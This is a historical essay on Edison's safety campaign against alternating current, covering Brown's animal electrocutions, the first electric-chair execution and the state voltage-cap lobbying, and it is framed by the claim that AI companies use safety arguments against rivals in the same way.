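# Edison's Safety Campaign Against Alternating Current, and the Charge That AI Companies Use Safety the Same Way

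## Two rival systems of electric light, 1882 to spring 1888

The war of the currents was a fight between American electrical companies in the late 1880s and early 1890s over how to send electricity through a city. Thomas Edison's companies sold direct current (DC), which flows one way, at low voltage. George Westinghouse, a Pittsburgh manufacturer who had made his name in railroad equipment, sold alternating current (AC), which reverses direction many times a second, at high voltage. The Edison side told the public and lawmakers that its rival's current was too deadly to allow. People now cite the episode in arguments about artificial intelligence, because critics charge that the leading AI companies talk about danger for the same reason, to impose legal burdens on their competitors. The strength of the comparison depends on the history, and the price of copper shaped much of that history.

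### Copper and voltage

Arc lighting came first. An arc lamp makes light by driving a current across the gap between two carbon rods. Carlson (1995), in *The Coordination of Business Organization and Technological Innovation within the Firm*, gives 2,500 candlepower for a typical arc lamp and 16 for one of Edison's bulbs. Arc lamps suited streets and factories. Companies wired them in series on a single loop, and because the voltages of lamps on such a loop add up, the generator had to supply 3,000 volts or more through wires hung over the pavement.

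Edison wanted to light rooms, and his New York station of 1882 sent out direct current at about 110 volts. The bulbs ran on the same voltage, so the station needed only wires between the generator and its customers. Batteries could keep the system running during a breakdown, several generators could supply one network, and direct current drove motors well, which alternating current at the time did not. But a station could serve only customers less than a mile away, so it had to be located among them.

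Voltage is electrical pressure, current is the amount flowing, and the power delivered is the two multiplied together. To deliver power P at voltage V, a wire must therefore carry a current I = P/V. The wire turns some of the power into heat, and that loss is I²R, where R is the wire's resistance. Putting the first expression into the second and dividing by P gives the share of the power lost:

share lost = PR/V²

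If a company wants to deliver the same power over the same distance and lose the same share on the way, the wire's resistance, R, can rise with the square of the voltage. Resistance is inversely proportional to the wire's cross-section, so the copper needed falls with the square of the voltage. Going from 110 volts to 1,000 multiplies the voltage by about 9.1 and cuts the copper to about 1/83. Going twice as far at the same voltage takes four times the copper, because the wire must be twice as long and have twice the cross-section.

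The rule holds for direct current too, but alternating current added a cheap way to lower the voltage again at the far end. A transformer (engineers of the 1880s called it a converter) is a pair of wire coils on one iron core. Alternating current in the first coil makes a constantly changing magnetic field, which drives a current in the second coil at a voltage set by the ratio of turns between the two. A steady direct current makes a steady field, which drives no current in the second coil.

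Westinghouse bought the American rights to a European transformer in 1885. His engineer William Stanley improved the design and used it to light the main street of Great Barrington, Massachusetts, in March 1886. The first commercial station opened in Buffalo on 30 November 1886, according to *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes, 1958). Hughes adds that Westinghouse invented none of the main components and that his achievement was the complete system. The system sent out current at about 1,000 volts and lowered the voltage close to the customer, and its circuits could run for seven miles.

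In 1883 Edison introduced a "three-wire" network, in effect two 110-volt circuits sharing a middle wire. It saved a good deal of copper but, as Hughes notes, long-distance transmission remained prohibitively expensive. In a letter to Edison of November 13th, 1886, his colleague Edward Hibberd Johnson sketched a three-wire station with 1,500 volts on each side and 3,000 across the pair, feeding converter stations. Johnson, as president of the Edison Electric Light Company, would soon sign its attack on high voltage. His plan was only a sketch, but the company had evidently not ruled out high voltage on principle.

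### What Edison stood to lose

At the end of 1887 there were 121 Edison central stations, built over five years. Westinghouse had 68 after little more than one year, and the Thomson-Houston Electric Company of Lynn, Massachusetts, which sold both kinds of current, had built another 22.

The low-voltage system was also becoming harder to sell. Copper was getting more expensive after a French syndicate bought up much of the world's output in 1887, and Yurtseven, in a Turkish study of the dispute, thinks this very probably explains why the DC side went on the attack when it did. Edison's salesmen kept losing municipal contracts to cheaper AC bids. Johnson warned that a company selling only DC could not do business in small towns, or even in mid-sized cities. The engineer Frank Sprague had recommended in a confidential 1886 report that the firm adopt AC, which it could have done because it held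 an option on a good Hungarian transformer patent.

Edison refused. He seems to have expected the courts to settle the matter. In an 1888 letter to Johnson, he said he was trying to fit out a system for the small-town trade, and added that "if we win in litigation we will get paid" for the plants his competitors were selling.

### Whether he believed it

So the Edison side had strong commercial reasons to find alternating current dangerous, but there is fairly good evidence that Edison sincerely believed it was. The best evidence is his letter to Edward Hibberd Johnson in November 1886, when Westinghouse was starting up and more than a year before the public campaign. "Just as certain as death Westinghouse will kill a customer within six months," he wrote, meaning within six months of the first installation of any size. He added that the system was new and would need a great deal of experimenting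 before it worked in practice.

A private letter is better evidence of belief than a pamphlet, but it isn't perfect, since some of Edison's own people wanted AC and he had an argument to win inside the firm. He also disliked the system for other reasons. In notes to Johnson from the same month, he filled thirteen pages with explanations and percentages on the energy AC would waste, and claimed that an alternating generator could never be more than 70 percent efficient.

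A remark Edison made in 1882, when he had no AC competitor, is harder to explain by rivalry. An animal-welfare advocate asked him about humane killing, and he recommended an alternating-current generator, which he said would kill the largest animals instantly. *The Papers of Thomas Edison* (edited by Israel, Carlat, Collins and colleagues) quotes this reply and concludes that his beliefs about AC "seemingly were in earnest", though he cited no medical authority for them and later pushed them to "incendiary extremes". He had begun to do so by the end of 1887, when he told a correspondent that Westinghouse's machines were the best apparatus for executing criminals.

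Elihu Thomson, the inventor behind Thomson-Houston, also worried about the safety of AC, and his concern carries weight because he had AC equipment to sell. In March 1885 he sketched a system that used a transformer to step 1,000 volts down to 110. If the insulation between the transformer's two coils failed, the street voltage would pass straight into the house wiring and lamp fittings. He therefore put a fuse on the high-voltage side and grounded the low-voltage side, so that a stray high-voltage current would run to earth before it reached anyone's hand. According to Hughes, Thomson advised against AC altogether until he had a protective device for the transformer. On his advice, the company held off installing AC in homes while he worked on making it safer, and it shipped its first AC machine only in May 1887.

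Thomson's caution also had a commercial side, and he saw nothing wrong with that. In March 1888, Carlson reports, he proposed that every station using Thomson-Houston's AC equipment carry its latest safety devices and that the company advertise this. Bad publicity would then force Westinghouse to fit such devices too, and Thomson-Houston owned the patents on the best of them. Thomson sincerely thought AC dangerous and knew how to make it safer, and he also expected his plan to put a competitor at a disadvantage. But his own sales department let him down. Utilities in a hurry to make money left out the safety equipment and used poorly insulated wire, and by February 1889 Thomson was telling his superior that "it would be better not to have the business" than to run such risks.

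### "A Warning"

The Edison Electric Light Company made its case in print with *A Warning from the Edison Electric Light Co.*, a pamphlet of more than eighty pages signed by Johnson. The library catalogue dates it 1887, but it contains a legal opinion dated 28 December 1887, and its release is usually dated to February 1888, when Johnson sent it to newspapers and to firms that had bought from his competitors or were considering it. By then Edison was working mostly on other things in his laboratory and served the lighting companies as a consultant, so the pamphlet is better read as the company's position than as his own.

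The text consists of five "cautions" followed by appendices. Danger, the subject it is known for, is the fourth caution and takes up two of the thirty-one pages of main text. According to the first caution, Edison's lamp patent of 1880 and his distribution patent of August 1887 cover the whole industry, and a hundred-odd suits are pending. Buyers as well as sellers of infringing equipment are "admonished and warned" that they will owe damages. The second caution is that customers should not rely on a competitor's promise to pay those damages for them.

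The third concerns money, and puts the energy lost between generator and lamp at 14.7 percent for Edison and 35.3 percent for Westinghouse. Most of that gap comes from rating the alternating generator at 70 percent efficiency, the figure Edison had privately given Johnson as its upper limit. An appendix compares two Minneapolis plans, with copper at 17 cents a pound, to try to show that AC does not even save on materials. Dividing its copper weights by its lamp counts gives about 14 pounds per lamp for Edison and 8.5 for Westinghouse, before counting the low-voltage wires on the Westinghouse side. Westinghouse becomes more expensive only once the transformers are added, at $1.50 a lamp. The plans were for different numbers of lamps, so they can't test the 1/83 rule, but they do show how far the cost of other equipment could reduce the saving on copper. They also show that a rise in the price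 of copper would hurt Edison's system more.

According to the fourth caution, a committee of the British House of Commons had taken 250 to 300 volts as the safe limit, and anything from 500 to 2,000 volts "jeopardizes life". (The Edison camp later asked legislators to cap voltage at 300.) Reversing the current "increases this destructiveness enormously", and high-voltage AC would therefore be "legislated out of existence in a very brief period" if it did not die naturally first. By the caution's account, there had "never been a single instance of loss of life" from the current in Edison's own system.

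Some of the pamphlet's argument was sound. It points out that a defect in a transformer, or a lightning strike, could carry the street voltage indoors, which is the failure Thomson was designing against. Insurers worried too, and the pamphlet quotes a Boston Board of Fire Underwriters rule, issued on 1 November 1887, that transformers on alternating circuits must stay outside buildings. It also reports real deaths from AC. A correspondent in New Orleans told Johnson that the Westinghouse system there had killed two men in its first eight months. A local newspaper described one fatal accident, in which a man working on a pole slipped and fell across wires whose insulation had been stripped so that they could be tied in place.

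That accident happened about nine months after the Buffalo station opened. Edison's private forecast had not been foolish, although the victim was a workman rather than a customer and the accident came a little later than he had predicted.

There was much less evidence for the claim that alternation itself made current so much deadlier. The pamphlet offers a professor's opinion and some alarming anecdotes, but no experiment comparing the two currents at equal voltage. The dead it lists include a Detroit lineman found hanging in the wires of a Brush arc-lighting circuit and a young lamp inspector in Harlem who took hold of a badly insulated arc lamp. But the pamphlet's third caution classes the arc companies' systems as high-pressure *direct* current. If that is right, several of the victims died from the kind of current Edison sold, at many times his voltage, so their deaths are good evidence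 that high voltage was dangerous but not that alternation was.

### The wires over New York

Unlike Chicago and most European cities, New York did not make companies bury high-voltage lines. By the end of 1887, lighting wires carrying up to 6,000 volts ran over Manhattan among the lines for telephones, telegraphs and burglar alarms. About a third of the wires had been abandoned by defunct companies, and these sagged and fell across the live ones. One electrician said the insulation was about as useful as a rag soaked in molasses. The blizzard of March 1888 brought down many lines and strengthened the case for putting them underground, but Western Union won an injunction against doing so. The United States Illuminating Company, an arc-lighting firm, went to court to challenge a bill that would give companies ninety days to bury their wires. It maintained that its AC lines were perfectly safe.

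On 15 April a broken telegraph wire killed a fifteen-year-old boy. The wire had picked up current from one of the United States Illuminating Company's lines. The Edison Electric Light Company had already reprinted a report from the previous December about a fourteen-year-old in Brooklyn who grabbed a broken telegraph wire lying across an electric-light wire and escaped with a burned hand and a cut scalp. Two weeks after the April death, another lighting line killed a clerk, and in May a lineman for the Brush company died cutting one of the company's wires.

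Accounts of that spring generally describe the current as alternating, although arc lighting companies used both kinds and the Edison pamphlet had classed their systems as direct current. These deaths came mostly from street lighting, which ran at thousands of volts through rotting overhead wires, and not from the indoor system Westinghouse was selling in competition with Edison. The New York papers, which had been comparing electric light with gas, began writing about "death by wire". The public directed its anger at both high voltage and alternating current, and in June an electrical engineer named Harold P. Brown wrote to one of those papers to argue that alternating current should be eliminated.

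## The animal experiments and the electric chair, 1888 to 1890

Harold P. Brown was a largely self-taught engineer of thirty who had installed arc lights for the Brush company and now worked as a consultant in New York. His letter to the *New York Evening Post* of 5 June 1888 is mostly about arc lighting, though writers usually quote it for calling alternating current "damnable". Brown blamed nearly all the arc-light deaths on what he called a "pulsating" current, which came in surges because of the way two leading makers built their generators. The letter opens with three deaths, and by his own account arc circuits of this kind had caused two of them, those of a boy and a clerk. Yet he wanted the city to forbid alternating current and asked only for better insulation for the pulsating current.

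He reported no measurements and argued against AC by analogy with the battery coils that doctors used for shock treatment. In those coils, a weak current became painful or even deadly once the coil broke it into rapid pulses. "It is the rapid succession of shocks that kills," he wrote, and he treated AC as the extreme case.

Other engineers, some of them Westinghouse employees, pointed this out in July to New York's Board of Electrical Control, which oversaw the city's wires. They described electricians who had survived AC shocks of up to 1,000 volts. Brown himself had patented ways to run incandescent and arc lamps on the same high-voltage circuit (Hughes lists several patents from 1885 onwards), and he had to reply that he had never meant such voltages for homes.

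Brown needed experiments. According to his circular of December 1888, he called on Edison, whom he had never met, to borrow some instruments, and to his surprise Edison offered him the use of the laboratory in Orange, New Jersey. Edison also lent him an assistant, Arthur Kennelly, later a professor at Harvard. Kennelly testified that Edison often let near strangers work there. Edison's conditions for Brown were less usual. Kean (2021), in *The Cruel Animal Testing Behind Thomas Edison's Quest*, reports that Edison told Brown to keep quiet about the work and to do it at night, when nobody would hear the dogs.

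### The dogs at Columbia College

Someone put up a sign near the laboratory offering a quarter for each stray dog. Over about a month, Brown shocked the dogs with both alternating and direct current, at 300 to 1,400 volts. The dogs ranged from terriers to Saint Bernards, which made the results hard to compare.

On 30 July 1888, Harold Brown brought a 76-pound Newfoundland mix before an invited audience at Columbia College and shut it in a wooden cage. He wrapped wet cotton and bare copper wire around its right foreleg and left hind leg, then gave it direct-current shocks at rising voltages, up to 1,000. The dog was in great distress but survived. Brown then switched to alternating current, and the dog died at 330 volts by some accounts and 300 according to Kennelly's letter to the *Electrical Review*. Many people had shouted for him to stop, and others had walked out.

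The obvious objection was that the direct current had already weakened the dog. P. H. Van der Weyde attacked the experiments in a paper to the National Electric Light Association, a trade body. In his letter replying to Van der Weyde, Kennelly defended Brown for several pages but conceded that Van der Weyde's paragraph on what could be deduced from the Columbia dog was "undeniable". The association was no more careful than Brown. After hearing the paper, its members resolved unanimously that neither current was dangerous, although several people had died in the streets of New York a few months earlier.

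Brown held a second demonstration on 3 August and killed three dogs with 300 volts of AC, without first shocking them with DC. This answered the objection that DC had already weakened the dog in the first demonstration, but the new demonstration no longer compared the two currents. A fair test would have given many dogs of similar size a single shock each, of either AC or DC, through the same contacts and for the same length of time.

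Critics also said that the currents Brown compared were unequal. He reported volts, but the harm depends on the current that passes through the body, and the same voltage can drive very different currents depending on the contacts and the circuit. At court hearings in 1889, his opponents accused him of having used a weak direct current and a strong alternating one. The state's witnesses could not fully answer, Hughes notes, because engineers did not yet fully understand AC theory or have reliable ways to measure AC power. It is easier to dismiss the suspicion that AC seemed deadlier only because its peak voltage is higher than its rated voltage. An alternating voltage rated at 300 volts in the usual way peaks at about 420, far below the 1,000 volts of DC that the dog survived.

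### What later measurements show

Brown was right that AC is more dangerous than DC at equal current, at least for shocks that last longer than a heartbeat. In the mid-twentieth century the American engineer Charles Dalziel had volunteers hold a live conductor while he raised the current until they could no longer let go. For the average man, this happened at about 16 milliamperes (thousandths of an ampere) of 60-cycle AC. The DC figure was about 76 milliamperes, though it is less clear-cut because a steady current doesn't lock the muscles in the same way.

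The usual cause of death from electric shock is ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart muscle quivers and stops pumping. For a long shock between hand and feet, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes electrical standards, puts the danger threshold at roughly 40 milliamperes for AC and 150 for DC. For shocks shorter than about a fifth of a second, the AC and DC thresholds are nearly the same.

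Nerve and muscle respond mostly to changes in current. A steady current stimulates them when it starts and stops, and much less in between. AC stimulates them again on every cycle, so the hand stays clenched around the wire and the shock continues. The heart has a short period in each beat when a stimulus can throw it into fibrillation, and a series of stimuli lasting a whole beat will hit that period. Repeated stimuli can also set off extra beats that leave the heart easier to disturb. So Brown's "rapid succession of shocks" was a reasonable guess. Although one battered dog was poor evidence, the gap he reported between a survivable 1,000 volts and a fatal 300 or so is close to the modern ratio.

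None of this settles which lighting system was safer. Current is voltage divided by resistance, and Edison testified in 1889 that his assistants had measured the human body at about 1,000 ohms on average. With that figure, a person who took the full voltage of each circuit would receive the following currents:

| Circuit | Voltage | Current through the body | Fibrillation possible from about |
|---|---|---|---|
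| Edison lamp | 110 DC | 110 mA | 150 mA |
| Westinghouse lamp | 100 AC | 100 mA | 40 mA |
| Westinghouse street wire | 1,000 AC | 1,000 mA | 40 mA |
| Arc-light street wire | 3,000 DC | 3,000 mA | 150 mA |

Dry skin has a higher resistance, so most household shocks would have been weaker than this. Edison's customers had the safest current, but a lineman on a DC arc circuit could receive twenty times the fibrillation limit. Westinghouse's customers were in danger from the street voltage only if a transformer failed, and Thomson had already worked out how to guard against that. The number of deaths depended a good deal on insulation and on who could reach the wires. Westinghouse also said that direct-current equipment started fires, a danger that experiments on dogs could not measure.

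### A dentist's idea

The electric chair began with Alfred Southwick, a dentist in Buffalo, before Westinghouse entered the electrical business. In 1881 he heard about a drunken dock worker who had grabbed a generator and died at once. He worked with a local physician and the city's animal-welfare society to develop a method, electrocuting hundreds of stray dogs. In 1882 and 1883 he published articles proposing that electricity replace hanging, with the prisoner held in something like a dental chair. After a series of botched hangings in New York, Governor David B. Hill appointed a commission in 1886 to find a better method, with Southwick as a member.

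Southwick wrote to Edison on 8 November 1887 to ask what current would be certain to kill, what machinery Edison would recommend and what it would cost. Edison opposed the death penalty and at first wanted nothing to do with the matter. When Southwick pressed him, Edison replied on 19 December and named Westinghouse's machines. He put the cost of the whole plant at hardly more than $2,500. He wrote that even the slightest contact with the machines' current "produces instantaneous death", and he cited the New Orleans deaths.

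Biographers sometimes treat this letter as the start of the campaign. They may be right, but its recommendation could have other explanations. Southwick had asked for a practical recommendation with prices, Westinghouse was the main American manufacturer of AC equipment, and Edison had already recommended AC for killing animals in 1882. His exaggeration about the slightest contact is harder to excuse.

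Hill signed the law on 4 June 1888, to take effect at the start of 1889. It replaced hanging with electrocution but did not specify the kind of current. When a state official asked Edison how best to carry it out, he replied, "Hire out your criminals as linemen to the New York electric lighting companies."

### Calves, a horse and three generators

The Medico-Legal Society, an association of New York doctors and lawyers, took on working out the details. Frederick Peterson, who chaired its committee, had assisted Brown at Columbia. Some members objected that the dogs in Brown's experiments were smaller than people and that his methods were unscientific. In November the committee recommended 3,000 volts without choosing between alternating and direct current.

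Brown went back to Edison's laboratory to change their minds. Frank S. Hastings, secretary and treasurer of the Edison Electric Light Company, arranged it with Kennelly because he did not want to trouble Edison. On 5 December 1888, in front of Edison, reporters and members of the society, Brown killed four calves and a lame horse with AC at about 750 volts. Kean gives 770 volts for the first calf, which weighed 124 pounds. Brown had shown that AC could kill an animal as heavy as a man, but because he used no direct current, he had not shown that DC at the same voltage would have failed to.

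A week later the society endorsed 1,000 to 1,500 volts of AC for executions. In a circular, Brown pointed out that the lighting companies called this voltage safe, and he named it the "executioner's current". In a letter to the *New York Post* dated 10 December, Westinghouse protested that reports of the test would mislead the public. In the version that the New York papers carried on the 13th, he again accused Brown of working for the Edison company and boasted that his own firm had taken orders for 48,000 lights in October alone, against 44,000 a year for Edison's. Brown responded by challenging Westinghouse to "An Electrical Duel", which Westinghouse declined. Brown would have taken shocks of direct current while Westinghouse took alternating current, at rising voltages, until one of them gave up.

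In March 1889 the state's superintendent of prisons asked Brown to supply the generators. Westinghouse did not want his machines used for executions, and in a letter to Edison on 8 March, Hastings described a week spent trying to "buy, borrow or steal a Westinghouse dynamo" for further tests. Charles Coffin, the president of Thomson-Houston, then obtained three used Westinghouse generators by giving their owners new Thomson-Houston machines in exchange. He did not want his own company's equipment in the death chamber, and he hoped to use a Westinghouse machine in a public test that would discredit Westinghouse's efficiency claims. By May Brown could tell Edison that the state had bought all three.

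### "Westinghoused"

The editor of *Notes and Queries* asked Edison to name the new punishment, and he suggested "ampermort", "dynamort" and "electromort". Eugene Lewis, one of Edison's lawyers, rejected all three in a letter to another, Sherburne Eaton, on 1 June 1889. Lewis complained that "mort" means being dead, not being put to death, and that "dynamort" mixed Greek with Latin. He proposed "electricide" instead. He also joked that, since the state was going to use Westinghouse's dynamo, people might speak of a criminal as "westinghoused", or condemned "to the westinghouse", just as the French had honoured Dr Guillotin.

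Later writers have attributed the joke to Edison. American Heritage's *Edison and the Electric Chair* (2025) credits him with the suggestion, but the words it quotes are Lewis's. Lewis may not have been the only one to think of it, because "Westinghoused" also appeared in a *New York Times* discussion that spring, along with "Gerrycide", after the head of the execution commission, and "Browned". The public instead settled on "electrocution", which the *Times* hated.

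### Kemmler

William Kemmler, a Buffalo produce seller, was the first prisoner to face the electric chair. He had killed his common-law wife, Tillie Ziegler, with a hatchet in March 1889. After his conviction in May, W. Bourke Cockran, an expensive and well-connected lawyer, took up his appeal and argued that electrocution was cruel and unusual punishment. Cockran had no connection with Kemmler but was connected to Westinghouse, who was apparently paying him.

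The hearings opened on 9 July and reversed the usual positions. Westinghouse's side now had to argue that AC might torture a man without killing him, and Edison's side that it would kill him quickly and painlessly. Cockran attacked Brown's credentials and the animal tests. Edison testified that 1,000 volts of AC would easily kill any man, and many newspaper readers seem to have believed him. A judge rejected the appeal in October, and the US Supreme Court refused to intervene in May 1890.

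The staff at Auburn prison tested the equipment on a horse on 5 August 1890. The next day they sent about 1,000 volts through Kemmler for 17 seconds, and a doctor declared him dead. Then witnesses noticed that he was breathing. A second shock of about 2,000 volts singed his hair and flesh, and some of the spectators tried to leave the room. The execution took about eight minutes in all, and Westinghouse said they would have done better with an axe.

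Edison had written that the slightest contact would cause instant death, and Brown had claimed in his circular that one-sixth of the lighting companies' voltage would do so. Kemmler had taken roughly the full lighting voltage, through electrodes fixed to his head and the base of his spine, and it had not killed him. The Edison camp had been far too certain, though that does not make AC safe.

### The stolen letters and Edison's own part

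Brown always denied that he worked for the Edison company. On 25 August 1889, while Kemmler's appeal was pending, the *New York Sun* printed forty-five letters stolen from his desk, under a headline that included the words "Paid by One Electric Company to Injure Another". Hughes accepts the letters as authentic because Brown offered a $500 reward for the thief and acknowledged that the *Sun* had printed some of the stolen papers. Most of the letters concerned his dealings with Thomson-Houston over the generators.

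The $5,000 that many accounts mention comes from Brown's letter to Edison of 27 March 1889. Brown asked for that sum to buy the state's generators and run the efficiency test, and promised that Thomson-Houston would appear to be behind it. He explained that the Edison company's officers did not want to go ahead without Edison's approval, and that "a word from you will carry it through". Later accounts commonly say that the company paid, but the letter is only a request, so it doesn't prove that the company paid or that Edison agreed.

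The evidence against Hastings is much stronger, and some of it comes from outside the stolen papers. Four days before the first Columbia demonstration, Hastings asked Edison's secretary to make sure Edison sent Brown a letter Brown had requested, because it was "a matter of great importance to us". The day after the second demonstration, Brown wrote to Kennelly that Hastings would take the bill for a voltmeter promised to the college, and that with no AC men present it was "just as well that there should have been no Edison man there". In January 1889 Hastings reported to Edison that Brown's circular had gone to officials and leading businessmen in every American town of more than 5,000 people. In February he gave Brown a list of Missouri's legislators and state officers and asked him to send each a pamphlet. Company records suggest that using Brown was Hastings's idea, in retaliation for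 Westinghouse bids in Denver and Minneapolis that he considered unscrupulous.

Edison did less, but he lent Brown the laboratory and Kennelly, watched the calves die, and in March 1889 signed a testimonial for Brown to show to the mayor of Scranton, Pennsylvania. In June, Kennelly wrote to Brown "at Mr. Edison's instance" with advice for the Kemmler hearings. He suggested that Brown answer the charge that electrocution would mutilate the prisoner by offering to pass a strong current through a corpse in a hospital, with the skin in salt water to prevent burns. Brown replied on 9 July that he had acted on the suggestion in his testimony that morning. When New York's attorney general wanted Edison as a witness too, Brown passed on the request.

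That month, Edison denied under oath that he had been closely involved with Brown. Hughes concludes that Edison neither planned nor supervised the animal experiments, and the surviving letters mostly support this, since Hastings did the organising. Although Edison did not run the campaign, he knowingly helped it. He had vouched for Brown in writing four months earlier, Hastings had kept him informed about the circular and the search for a generator, and only weeks before he testified he had Kennelly advise Brown on his evidence.

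## The attempt to limit voltages, its failure, and how the story was retold

Harold Brown wanted a legal limit on the voltage of alternating current. On 8 June 1888, days after writing to the *Post*, he went before New York's Board of Electrical Control and asked it to set the limit at 300 volts. After the second demonstration at Columbia, he told a colleague he was sure the board would now impose it.

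### What a 300-volt limit would have cost

The copper a circuit needs falls with the square of its voltage, so lowering Westinghouse's street voltage from 1,000 to 300 would have required (1,000/300)², or about 11, times as much copper. In the Edison company's pamphlet, the Minneapolis plan for Westinghouse works out at 8.5 pounds of copper per lamp. If that plan assumed the usual 1,000 volts, a 300-volt limit would have raised the figure to about 94 pounds, worth about $16 at 17 cents a pound. Edison's plan needed 14 pounds, worth about $2.40.

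Westinghouse would have shortened his circuits rather than buy that much copper. For the same weight of copper, the same power and the same loss, distance is proportional to voltage, so a seven-mile circuit would have shrunk to about two miles. He would have had to move his stations closer to their customers, onto the expensive city land that Edison was already paying for.

Over the same distance, a 300-volt circuit needs only about a seventh of the copper of a 110-volt one, so in theory alternating current would have kept some of its advantage under the cap. But Edison's three-wire network had already narrowed that gap, and Westinghouse would still have had to pay for transformers. The cap would therefore have removed most of the reasons to buy alternating current while leaving it legal.

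### The statehouses

The New York board did not adopt the limit. Hughes reports that Brown also tried the state legislature and the Board of Health. The Edison side took the idea to other states. Cole and Chandler's *A Model of Competitive Impression Management* (2019) studies the rivalry as a case of one firm trying to spoil another's reputation. Their summary for the LSE's business blog lists New York, Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania as places where Edison, by which they usually mean his whole camp, lobbied for voltage caps. They think he meant the caps to erase AC's savings and presented them as protection from danger. According to Political Capitalism's *Edison to Enron*, Edison's side sent Samuel Insull, his former private secretary and by then his top business executive, to lobby state legislators.

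Bills to limit voltages nearly passed in Virginia and Ohio. In Virginia, where the fight reached the Richmond newspapers in February 1890, opponents told legislators that fourteen cities and towns in the state used electricity and only two of them bought it from an Edison system. The bill's supporters must have found this awkward, because it made clear that Edison's side would gain and that a vote for the cap could be a vote against a legislator's hometown lighting company. Supporters probably faced the same problem in Ohio, since by 1890 companies running high-voltage circuits were lighting towns all over the country. The Edison camp might have had a better chance three years earlier, when its competitors had fewer customers.

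### Feeks and Edison's article

On 11 October 1889 an overhead line in New York killed John Feeks, a Western Union lineman. His body hung in the wires for 45 minutes, smoking and sparking, in front of a crowd that Edison estimated at several thousand. Four days later the chief inspector of the city's Health Department, who had been testing alternating circuits for leakage, recommended that the city prohibit high voltage on its wires. This was probably the closest Brown came to getting his law in New York.

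Edison now made his own case in public. Lloyd Bryce, the editor of the *North American Review*, had telegraphed him on 14 October asking for three or four hundred words on how to avoid the dangers of street wires, and Edison wrote ten pages. Bryce wanted the piece by Thursday, before the public forgot the circumstances. The telegrams, which are copied out in Edison's letter to Bryce of 14 October, show that the idea came from the magazine.

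Most New Yorkers wanted the wires underground, but Edison argued in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* that burying them would increase the danger. He said that no known insulation could hold a high-voltage current for long, and that once it failed in a crowded conduit, the current would jump to nearby telephone and low-voltage wires and follow them into houses and shops. In his own system, two buried conductors had crossed at William and Wall Streets and, at only 110 volts, melted several feet of iron tubing and the paving stones around it. He used the accident to suggest how much more damage 2,000 volts could do. He also compared burying the wires to trying to make a nitroglycerine factory in the city safe by putting it underground, which he said nobody would suggest.

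Edison proposed limiting the voltage. New York already limited the pressure in steam boilers and sent inspectors to check them, and he wanted the same for "electrical pressures". He admired the English law of 1882 that let the Board of Trade, a government department, make safety rules for electric lighting. It was a sensible model, but he knew that city inspection could work badly. When he was laying cables in New York at the start of the decade, the city made him pay for inspectors, who did little more than turn up on Saturdays to collect their wages.

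The limits Edison proposed suited his business. Direct current could go up to 600 or 700 volts, about three times the maximum on his own network. Less than two years earlier, his company's pamphlet had quoted 250 to 300 volts as the limit of safety. The new figure also allowed electric streetcars, which ran on direct current at about 500 volts. The Edison company would soon take over Frank Sprague's streetcar business. Edison found it difficult to name any safe voltage for alternating current, and his "personal desire would be to prohibit entirely" its use.

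Edison had some independent evidence that alternating current was more dangerous than direct current. The French scientist Arsène d'Arsonval had just reported that an alternating-current machine killed animals at anything above 120 volts, while a 420-volt battery killed them only if he repeatedly interrupted the current. But Edison went well beyond this evidence when he wrote that alternating current at lighting voltages meant "instantaneous death" for any living body.

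"This is no argument in favor of monopoly," Edison wrote, but in the next sentence he said that if the country ever did get a monopoly of electric lighting, "such subterfuges as these alternating systems" would neither prevent nor delay it. He also complained that burying high-voltage wires would be unjust to the "vendors of harmless supplies of electricity", of whom he was the largest. He said openly that his competitors used high voltage only to save money on copper and land.

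Burying the wires, though, would have cost those competitors a great deal and Edison almost nothing, because his New York cables were already underground. Gas companies in Chicago had pushed for a burial rule to make electric light more expensive. If Edison had only wanted to burden his rivals, he could have joined the popular demand for burial. He argued against it, either because he believed what he wrote about insulation or because burial, if it worked, would have made his competitors' systems respectable. I don't think the article shows which.

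### Whose wires were killing people

To rebut Brown's public claim that alternating current had caused thirty deaths, Westinghouse sent agents to investigate them. They found one that alternating current might have caused. The trade journal *Electrical Engineer* also investigated and found that Westinghouse's installations could account for two at most.

Brown's private list helps to explain how the two sides got such different totals. On 22 October 1889, at Edison's request, Brown sent him a list of the eighteen deaths from electric lighting that had come to his notice since July. Brown attributed ten to alternating current. Seven more involved pulsating current or the Brush and Thomson-Houston arc companies, and he was unsure about the last. He named Westinghouse's system in only one case, that of a telephone lineman in St. Louis. So alternating current was killing people, often on other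 companies' lines, and Westinghouse could truthfully say that few of the deaths involved his system. That defence became harder to make in 1890, when he bought the United States Illuminating Company, whose current had killed two of the men on the list.

Brown also gave Edison yearly totals of 10 deaths in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888, and blamed the increase on alternating current. But the number of lighting plants was growing quickly in those years, and newspapers, where Brown found many of his cases, were taking more interest in electrical deaths. Without a count of deaths per mile of wire or per station, his totals don't show how much of the increase, if any, was due to alternating current rather than the spread of electricity.

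The lighting companies went to court to keep their wires up. On his podcast *Pessimists Archive*, the journalist Jason Feifer describes two months of legal battles after Feeks's death, while building owners cut down the wires hanging from their own houses. The companies lost, and the city cut more than a million feet of wire. High-voltage lines then began to go underground. Edison had warned that burying them would only move the deaths indoors. He was right that insulation decays, but burial kept the wires away from the linemen and pedestrians who had been dying, without any limit on voltage.

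### The merger

By then Edison was losing control of his own companies. In January 1889 the financier Henry Villard, with backing from J. P. Morgan's bank, had combined them into Edison General Electric. The firm owned the patents for a complete alternating system. Edison told readers of the *North American Review* that his protest against this was recorded in the firm's minute-book, and that it would never sell the system with his consent. Within a few years its subsidiaries were adding alternating current without his consent. He had tried to develop some AC components himself, but the Thomas A. Edison Papers, a documentary project at Rutgers University, judges this work "too little and too late".

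In 1892 Edison General Electric merged with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric, which controlled about three-quarters of the American electrical business. Thomson-Houston was the stronger partner, and Edison left the lighting industry. The two firms had probably been discussing a merger since 1889, which may be one reason Thomson-Houston had been so willing to help Brown get Westinghouse's generators. General Electric and Westinghouse both sold alternating current. Westinghouse lit the Chicago World's Fair of 1893 and won most of the contract for the power station at Niagara Falls, and General Electric won a share.

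### Whether the campaign delayed alternating current

Westinghouse's sales show little sign of a delay. By 1889, a year into the campaign, his company led the incandescent lighting business. It ran short of cash in 1890 and had to put off work on an AC motor, but the shortage could have happened without Brown, because the company was expanding fast in an industry that needed enormous amounts of capital.

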